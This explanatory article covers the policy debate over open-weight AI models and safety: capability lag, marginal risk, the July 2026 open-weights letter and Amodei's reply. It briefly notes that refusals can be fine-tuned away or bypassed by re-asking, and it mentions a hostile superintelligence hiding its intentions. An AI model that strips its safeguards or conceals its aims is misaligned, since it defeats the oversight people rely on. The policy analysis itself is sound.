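# Compromises between open access to AI and AI safety

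## What open weights are and what the two sides want

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), publish the weights of some of their strongest models. The American company Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also keeps its strongest models closed, but it published the weights of two others in August 2025.

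Open-access advocates hold that capable models should be downloadable by default. Safety advocates hold that severe risks can justify limits on who gets a model, or on when and how a developer releases it. Developers, researchers and legislators have proposed or tried several compromises. A developer can test a model in its most dangerous form or remove dangerous knowledge from it before release. Other compromises include early access for defenders, release rules tied to measured risk or to a calendar, legal exemptions for open models, and common testing.

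### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the training data, and it accounts for most of the expense of developing the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who has the finished weights, and hardware with enough memory to hold them, can run the model without training it again.

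They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A user trains the finished model on a comparatively small set of new examples to adjust its weights for a particular task, such as drafting legal documents or working in a minority language. Developers use a similar procedure to teach a model to decline harmful requests. That behaviour is stored in the weights, so someone who has them can remove it with more training.

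"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although news coverage often treats the two as the same. Open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few demands on users, and an open-source model in the full sense also comes with its training code and data. Meta's Llama models meet neither condition, since Meta attaches restrictive licence terms and leaves out the training code. Bengio and colleagues set out the range of options in seven steps:

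| Level of access | What a user can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; the company keeps the model for itself (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application (Midjourney v7) |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Send requests from the user's own software (Claude 4) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights (GPT-5) |
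| Open-weight | Download the model and run it on the user's own computers (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | Download all of these, within licence terms that limit their use (BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Download all of these and use them for any purpose |

The important distinction is between offering fine-tuning through an API and releasing downloadable weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five things that change when a developer releases the weights: more people get access, they can customise the model more deeply, they can run and adapt it locally, the developer can no longer withdraw access, and it can no longer monitor or moderate use. Open-access advocates care about the first three changes and safety advocates about the last two. Compromise is hard because all five result from the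 same release. For example, a developer cannot give a hospital a copy that works with no outside connection and also monitor how the hospital uses it.

### The case for open access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, does not campaign for open release, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, fairly summarizes what people gain by downloading a model. They can host it privately, so no data goes back to the provider. They can adapt it, and they pay only for the computing power. They can also keep using the same version, because no provider can alter or retire the copy on their machines. Users of a hosted service have none of these assurances. The company may replace the model, and a researcher whose results depended on the old version may be unable to repeat them.

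Some research, including safety work by AISI's Model Transparency team, requires the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that publishing the weights also lets more people look for flaws, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

Open models cost less than closed ones in two AISI comparisons, which counted only hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It is unclear how much of the difference openness explains, because the figures use the prices that each developer advertises for its own service, and a developer can set those low for other reasons. Openness affects competition more directly by letting a customer who dislikes one host take the same model to another or run it in-house.

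A broader argument for open weights concerns concentrated power. If a few companies hold the only copies of the best models, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, writes in a foreword to their review that responsible openness is essential for India and the Global South. Open weights only partly address this concern. They let more people use and adapt a model, but training the next one is still limited to those who can pay for it, and downloaders depend on the developer continuing to publish its weights.

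There is also a security argument for openness. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Supporters of open weights made their wider case in a public letter, also in July 2026, and Anthropic replied.

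### The case for limits

A hosted model usually has several layers of protection. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and separate filters check its inputs and outputs. The company can also watch for suspicious use, close an account, or tighten a filter after an incident. Of these protections, downloaded weights include only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. Users can sometimes get past refusals without fine-tuning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers succeeded by asking again a few times.

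Safety advocates worry most about cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, gives malicious users strong hacking ability because simple techniques defeat its safeguards, though it grants that the same ability helps defenders. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so its comparison of their models calls for some caution.

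One of the main disputes is whether open weights help defenders as much as attackers. Papadatos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This seems right about hospitals, which have old equipment and small security teams, but it is weaker as a general claim, since a large software company with a capable model may repair its products quickly. Whether defenders benefit as much as attackers probably depends on the target, so evidence from one well-staffed company that defended itself does not settle the question.

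Nobody can recall published weights, which sets this case apart from ordinary arguments about risky products. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Corrections spread poorly for the same reason. A closed developer can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas an open developer can only publish a better version and hope that people install it. Products that other companies have already built on the old version keep its flaws. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

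Closed models also carry risks. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get round safeguards at a high rate, including on models that companies host themselves. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do everything that someone who downloads open weights can, with a more capable model. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. The safety case for closed models is therefore that they are safer than open ones, because their developers have more ways to notice and respond to misuse, and keep them after release.

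### Marginal risk

Both sides can accept that a release should be blamed only for the harm it adds. This idea is usually called marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. A model adds little risk if it repeats a dangerous procedure from a common textbook, but it may add a great deal if it saves an attacker months of expert work.

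The subtraction is hard to carry out, partly because people disagree about what the world would be like without the release. Zhang points out that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Suppose a closed model can already write working attack software, but its host blocks most requests for it. If an assessor treats that ability as already available, an equally capable open model adds almost nothing. If the assessor counts only what a criminal can get past the host's filters, the open model may add a lot. Much of the disagreement about particular releases stems from this choice.

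Another difficulty is that small increases in risk can accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Every release in a series can pass, yet the total risk can reach a level nobody would have approved at the start. For example, ten hypothetical releases that each raise a risk by 5 per cent together raise it by about 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues make this point in general terms, and it suggests that a developer or regulator who uses marginal risk also needs a fixed reference point.

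Testing cannot fully supply the missing numbers. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but, as Zhang quotes him, "cannot show that it is safe." An open model's test results have to be right before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a mistaken result later.

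### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones affects nearly every proposal. Until an open model gains a dangerous ability that closed models already have, the closed models' hosts can restrict that ability and defenders have time to prepare.

The most general measure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This method is lenient towards open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required a strictly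 higher central score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch thinks its figure may still understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Closed developers also do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

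AISI measured only cyber ability, in two ways. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran the models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal figure for the lag was six to ten months.

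AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well below the leading American models. The newest figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026), which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

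The two bodies used different tests on different models, so their numbers can't be read as a trend. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range for the lag in general and cyber ability. This is narrower than the "less than one year" that Bengio and colleagues gave in February. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, includes a consistent result of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures measures help with biological or chemical weapons, where the lag could be quite different.

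### Release, users and uses

People often conflate three questions when they argue about open models: whether a developer may release a model at all, who may use it, and what they may use it for. The provider of a closed model can answer each one separately. Anthropic, for instance, gave Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders but not to the public. This is a form of structured access, in which people use a model through a service or an approval process that lets the provider monitor and withdraw access.

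When a developer releases a model's weights publicly, anyone can download them. The developer can still set rules about how the model is used, as the BLOOM licence does, and criminal law forbids many more uses. But these rules are weaker because the developer cannot see what downloaders do. Bengio and colleagues observe that it is also unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone else has modified the model.

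Treating these questions separately narrows the dispute. A hospital's need to keep patient records on its own machines is a reason to let the hospital hold a copy of the weights, under contract if necessary, but a weaker reason to give everyone a copy. Papadatos's objection is about dangerous capabilities, so it is not a reason to restrict a model that lacks them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

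Any proposed compromise can then face four tests:

1. Does it reduce a named risk? A proposal should state the harm and the kind of person who might cause it. Zhang complains that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, and a measure that stops a novice may do nothing against a well-funded group.
2. Does it keep the benefits of downloading? These are private use, adaptation, a stable copy and the chance to study the weights. A delayed release keeps them all but provides them late, while a hosted service for approved users keeps few of them.
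3. Can someone other than the developer check it? For open weights the check has to come before release, and it has to include attempts to remove the safeguards, because some downloaders will make the same attempts.
4. Does it survive a developer who does not take part? With a lag of four to seven months, one company's restraint may delay a capability only until a company elsewhere publishes a model that has it. Some measures keep part of their value even so. If defenders use the delay to repair their software, the repairs remain in place whoever publishes next.

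## The open-weights letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the American government had to decide how to respond to Moonshot AI, a developer outside its control, which announced Kimi K3 that month and promised to publish the model's weights by the 27th. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's essay *Kimi K3*, published on Interconnects, describes it as clearly the strongest open model so far and puts it perhaps three to five months behind the leading closed models. But a columnist at Semafor wrote after a week that K3 was far behind the top models at finding security flaws, and the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

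### What prompted the letter

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models since 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their products without a licence. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that these plans would harm innovation stopped them, but some of those colleagues later left the government, and K3 revived the idea of a ban.

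Officials also accused Moonshot of distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the company had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. In a 22 July post quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft. China denies that its developers have distilled unfairly and, according to the reporters Shepard and Eastland, has promised to answer any penalties with its own.

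Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers, appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 organisations, among them Amazon, the research group EleutherAI and Lambert's Interconnects AI. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as the only leading AI developer to decline.

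### The signatories' argument

The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many government systems. They argue that the United States should measure its leadership in AI by how widely the technology spreads through the economy, rather than by one leading model. In their view, open weights serve that aim by widening access, increasing competition and giving organisations more control, including over whatever they add to a model.

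The comparison with software is weaker than the letter implies. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open-source projects run mainly on contributed labour, whereas training a model also requires funding for expensive hardware and energy. Artzi is a Cornell professor who discloses that he currently works for Google DeepMind. Software is also easier to inspect. A programmer can often find a flaw by reading the code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and work out everything the model will do.

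The signatories then concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude only that prohibition is the wrong response, and they give several reasons:

- Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.
- Closed models can also fail or be misused, sometimes in ways that outsiders cannot detect.
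- Dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
- Open weights let more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

They ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, which surprised Willison, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying.

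The word "premature" leaves room for later restrictions, but the signatories do not say what would justify them. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard works poorly for open weights if a harm has to happen before anyone acts, because the weights that caused it will already be in circulation. But if a convincing result in a pre-release test counts as a demonstration, the standard is close to what Anthropic proposes.

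### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition without addressing either of his main fears.

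His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. Publishing model weights matters little to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. He also fears that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Like other safety advocates, he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones for these dangers, since nobody can withdraw them. But a ban on use by American businesses would not stop criminals, since they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

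Amodei proposes three measures instead. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to pursue smugglers. More computing power generally produces more capable models, and China makes few advanced chips, so he expects these restrictions to keep Chinese developers from overtaking American ones.

Amodei also wants action against industrial-scale distillation. He says it lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best American models despite having fewer chips, but not overtake them. Lambert doubts that distillation contributed much to K3. If Lambert is right, stopping it would widen the gap between open and closed models less than Amodei suggests.

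Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, for instance through modular training. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part.

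The reply does not define "sufficiently capable" or explain what happens to an open model that fails the mandatory test. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or limit who uses it, and then release it. An open developer has fewer remedies, and if retraining does not work, the test becomes a ban on that model. Amodei's position is consistent, since he rejects a ban on open models as a category, but an open developer could reasonably want to know what counts as passing before supporting his position.

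### Where the two texts agree and differ

| Claim or proposal | The signatories | Amodei | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should not ban open models as a category | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Open weights widen access and give customers control | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Open weights strengthen competition | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses | Mostly agreed |
| Developers lose control of published weights | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
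| Targeted measures should deal with improper distillation | Yes, while protecting ordinary distillation | Yes, with a crackdown on industrial-scale operations | Agreed in principle |
| Openness makes safeguards easier to develop | Yes | Not necessarily | Disputed |
| Wide access helps defenders | Yes | It may help attackers more | Disputed |
| Dependence on a few closed models is dangerous | Yes | No answer in the reply | Not addressed by Amodei |
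| Government should fund computing power and shared tools | Yes | No position in the reply | Not addressed by Amodei |
| Capable models should pass mandatory tests before release | No position | Yes | Not addressed by the signatories |
| The United States should keep advanced chips from China | No position | Yes | Not addressed by the signatories |

The disagreement in the two disputed rows is narrower than it looks. Amodei objects to the idea that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories write more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if attackers gained more. But their case against restrictions depends on the stronger claim that defenders gain more than attackers. If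 attackers gained more from a particular release, the defenders' smaller gain would be a poor reason to allow it.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

Some evidence supports the letter's argument about defenders, which concerns computer security. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July intrusion because the closed models' safety guardrails had blocked its analysis. Lambert argues that a ban on Chinese models would make such problems common, because American defenders would have only closed models that restrict security work, while attackers elsewhere could still use open ones.

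Anthropic had made a similar argument on its own behalf. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that on 12 June the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not practically enforce the ban on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It objected that other models already offered the capability in question, and about 100 security leaders complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

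These cases are good evidence that removing a model can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence that publishing one helps defenders more than attackers. A ban on using a published model affects law-abiding companies and leaves criminals with their copies, whereas a limit on publication keeps the model from both. Amodei agrees with the signatories about bans on use but has doubts about publication. The Hugging Face case provides little evidence about publication because it does not show what attackers could do with the same model. The White House's later framework for reviewing models makes a similar distinction. It covers models before release and, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), expressly does not restrict open models afterwards.

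Defenders can also get some of the benefit without published weights. Uren's newsletter reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Researchers probably found them with AI tools, though nobody has confirmed this. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving selected security firms early access to closed models for some months. Such programmes help the organisations a developer selects, but others may still need a model they can run themselves.

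The evidence for Amodei's side has gaps too. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This large difference in compliance does not show how many attacks would succeed with the model's help, or how many the model would help defenders prevent, and it applies only to the versions tested.

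Amodei's case is more persuasive in biology, which the signatories do not discuss. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines. An attacker would need to succeed only once, while defenders would have to identify the virus, develop and test a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it, and get it to millions of people. A downloaded model might speed up the design work but would do much less for clinical trials and manufacturing, so defenders would still be slower than attackers using the same model.

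However, Amodei's argument depends on a prediction about what future models "may" be able to do, and the practical difficulty of laboratory work could limit attackers for longer than he fears. Governments can also reduce the asymmetry by stockpiling protective equipment or improving outbreak detection, which would help regardless of who published the next model.

Amodei wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. Testing can measure how much a model helps someone attempt an attack, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast hospitals install software fixes and how fast a factory can produce a vaccine, which testing cannot measure. On present evidence, the letter's position seems reasonable for computer security with models no stronger than today's open ones, but the letter gives little reason to release a model that provides serious help with biological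 weapons.

### Commercial motives

Many critics attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign to its business interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, wrote before the letter appeared that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." Bill Gurley of the investment firm Benchmark said that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Anthropic had a great deal at stake, since investors had valued it at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It may also have suffered a direct loss if, as the White House alleged, Moonshot distilled its Fable model to build K3.

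Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture, which means using regulation to protect an established company from competitors. He asks why Anthropic can't secure its own service if its models are as powerful as it claims. According to a footnote in Amodei's reply, described by PPC Land (2026), Anthropic bans the accounts it catches, but the operators use large numbers of fake accounts, and Anthropic often identifies them only after they have extracted a great deal. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for closed models, since it means that a host's monitoring can miss large-scale abuse for some time.

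Amodei mainly answers that he opposes the ban his company would profit from. He added in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading developers and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports this exchange, in which Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation but accepts that large companies probably find it easier to comply.

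This rebuts the charge that Anthropic wants a ban, but the company's three measures could still help its business. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models and charge less than Anthropic. A common test could also be harder for open models to pass, since their developers cannot rely on filters or account bans. Anthropic's possible gain is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds and run the tests, though it does not show that the measures are wrong.

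Many signatories have commercial interests of their own. Nvidia earned $89 billion of its $96.2 billion quarterly revenue from data centres, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), and it gains when more organisations run their own models. Artzi suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive interest, because if many companies train and run models, none may become strong enough to develop competing chips. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, gives the same account of Nvidia's finances, although he wants more support for open models. Amodei's chip controls would also limit Nvidia's sales in China, and the letter does not mention chip exports.

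Companies that host models benefit from open weights because someone still has to pay for the computing, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains. Signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell hosting, as do the large cloud companies. Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through one marketplace on 27 July. Moonshot wants a share of this business. Its licence requires hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to sign a separate agreement. Lambert thinks Microsoft and Meta have another reason to publish models, since cheap AI increases demand for their other products.

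These interests do not fully predict who signed. OpenAI and Google make most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet both signed after initially holding back. Amazon also signed, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies it as Anthropic's largest investor. Artzi suspects that public relations explains some of the later signatures. Since nearly everyone involved has money at stake, the most informative statements are probably those that go against the speaker's own interests. Companies that sell chips and hosting conceded that open weights carry distinct risks, and Amodei conceded that a ban on his cheaper competitors would do little for safety.

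### What open-model developers accept

The letter does not commit its signatories to any test, threshold or delay. Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI all endorsed its admission that developers lose control of published weights, but a regulator cannot infer from that admission alone which limits the three organizations would accept.

Lambert is more specific in his own essays. In his April Interconnects essay, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that the potential for cyberattacks might make it "morally grey" to release open models above some level of ability. He wanted independent measurement of the danger and, if defences proved weak, closer monitoring and possibly regulation of particular capabilities. In July he wrote that the best models should be available in a controlled, closed form several months before similar open ones. He also wants the government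 to become able to evaluate models itself, independently of the companies with the most money at stake.

His views are not based on alarm about current models. He thinks an open release of Mythos would have done relatively little harm, though he admits that public evidence on its hacking ability is limited. He also does not accept a general ban or any concession on distillation. Nothing enforces the delay he prefers. It has existed because open developers were slower, and he estimates that K3 shortened it. Once an open developer catches up, keeping the delay would require a rule or a voluntary promise.

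Reflection AI, an American open-model company that signed the letter, may accept such a rule. Lambert quotes a report that the company's representative asked the government in June to exempt open models from the government's framework based on their capabilities. That request implies that a sufficiently capable open model could fall under the framework, and it resembles Amodei's exemption for weaker models.

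Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to open weights for a different reason. In a post quoted by Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, he warned that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism". In a fuller copy of the post, Ball says he expects the state would end up providing AI as a public service. No safety test would answer this objection, because it is about who pays for AI. Lambert agrees with Ball that cheap open models reduce the profits of closed developers and so slow investment in more powerful models, but he welcomes this because it gives society more time to adapt. Some safety advocates might agree. Willison notes that Amodei himself signed a petition, published on 28 July, for tools to slow the most advanced AI development.

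Lambert and Amodei also agree that limits on powerful open models cannot work unless other countries, above all China, cooperate. Lambert thinks the world is far from a general agreement and notes that President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July. Uren, however, cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on open-weight models. Amodei hopes for limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI, which China has its own reasons to prevent. Such an agreement would probably be the easiest to reach, because it would not affect most open releases.

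## What follows if either side might be wrong

The companies behind the July letter admitted that open weights carry risks, but they did not say what evidence would justify a restriction. An open-access advocate can accept a small chance of disaster and still favour release, because keeping models closed has drawbacks too. But admitting the risk has no practical effect unless the advocate can also name a result that would change the decision. Safety advocates should likewise say what evidence would persuade them that a capable model is safe to publish. If no evidence could, they are asking for a permanent ban.

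In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society tried to state a shared position. They wrote that they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed. They called this judgment tentative because nobody yet had a good way to assess the overall effect of a release, and they accepted that some future models might need tighter limits. They also described release decisions as value judgments. Two people can agree that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about publishing it because one tolerates more risk.

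### The argument from irreversibility

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but publishing it cannot be undone. Waiting is therefore valuable when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. Bateman and colleagues recommend "precautionary friction" for the riskiest models, such as giving a few people access first and widening it gradually. A 2026 forum post, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, suggests basing restrictions on irreversibility and demonstrated risk, so that publishing weights would face a different threshold from offering hosted access.

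Open-access advocates can reply that withholding a model's weights may also become permanent. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum essay written when Llama 2 was a leading open model, shows how. It proposes that a developer should test a model for new kinds of harm, disclose any it finds, and publish the weights once society has protected itself against them. That protection might include requiring laboratories that make DNA to order to screen their customers. But the essay admits that those laboratories would have little reason to hurry and could "drag their feet forever", so it suggests fining them. One commenter expected the proposal to work as a ban for all but the largest developers, because nobody could rule out every new harm and small developers could not afford to try.

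Closed developers would also have a commercial reason to prolong a delay, and customers who build products on a hosted service may find it expensive to leave. The Cato Institute's November 2026 commentary *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes the loss of innovation and liberty from government restrictions as currently a greater risk than any threat to security.

Releasing a model openly is harder to reverse than restricting its release, because a legislature can repeal a restriction, whereas no government can collect every copy of a model. But a restriction may still last for decades if the people who benefit from it have enough influence, so advocates of waiting should count that possibility against their position.

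### A worked example

Suppose that a model is dangerous with probability *p*, and that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of *L*. A safe model provides a benefit of *B* in each of two periods. If the developer waits one period, it has a probability *q* of discovering that a dangerous model is dangerous, and it releases the model in the second period unless it finds a danger. For illustration, let *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 and *B* = 5.

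1. Releasing now has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × 2*B* − *pL*, which is 9.8 − 20 = −10.2.
2. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 4.9 − 10 = −5.1.
3. Waiting therefore avoids an expected harm of *pqL* = 10 and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* = 4.9. It is better by 5.1.

Waiting is the better choice here even though the model is 98 per cent likely to be safe. With the other numbers unchanged, it is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. But waiting is not worthwhile if it would reveal a real danger less than about a quarter of the time.

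Now suppose the delay has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, in which case nobody ever gets the model and society suffers an extra loss of 100 from concentrated power. The value of waiting becomes 0.9 × (−5.1) + 0.1 × (−100), or about −14.6. Releasing now is still worth −10.2, so waiting is worse by about 4.4. The two choices are equal when the chance of permanent delay is about 5.4 per cent.

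This comparison omits the choice of never releasing the model, which changes the result:

| Choice | If permanent closure has no extra cost | If permanent closure costs 100 and a delay has a 10 per cent chance of causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Wait one period | −5.1 | −14.6 |
| Never release | 0 | −100 |

Never releasing is the best choice if closure does no extra harm, because the expected harm from release (20) is about twice the expected benefit (9.8). If closure does an extra 100 in harm, never releasing is by far the worst choice. The best choice therefore depends heavily on how harmful permanent closure would be, which no test of the model can measure.

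The example leaves out several other possibilities. It assumes testing never mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one. It treats the harm as a single known amount, although a real model could cause anything from a few thefts to a pandemic. Another developer might publish a similar model during the wait, which would reduce both the harm avoided and the benefit lost. Defenders might use the delay to repair their systems, so even a dangerous model would do less damage. Some evidence might appear only once people start using the weights, in which case *q* would be low while the model stayed closed.

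### Alexander's concession from the safety side

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worries that superintelligent AI could escape human control, makes a concession like the one safety advocates ask of the other side. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he predicts that open weights will probably cause serious harm and that governments will then ban them. But he does not want safety advocates to campaign for a ban now. He thinks they should state their prediction honestly and let the "first foreshock", a small early disaster, settle the question.

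His reasons are partly political. He thinks people resist making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after one, so early campaigns use up goodwill and usually fail. He therefore argues that safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that would give no warning. In his view, these include a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it could win. He is less worried that an open model will take over, since closed models are about six months ahead. If the closed models are under control, their developers will have that time to warn everyone and prepare.

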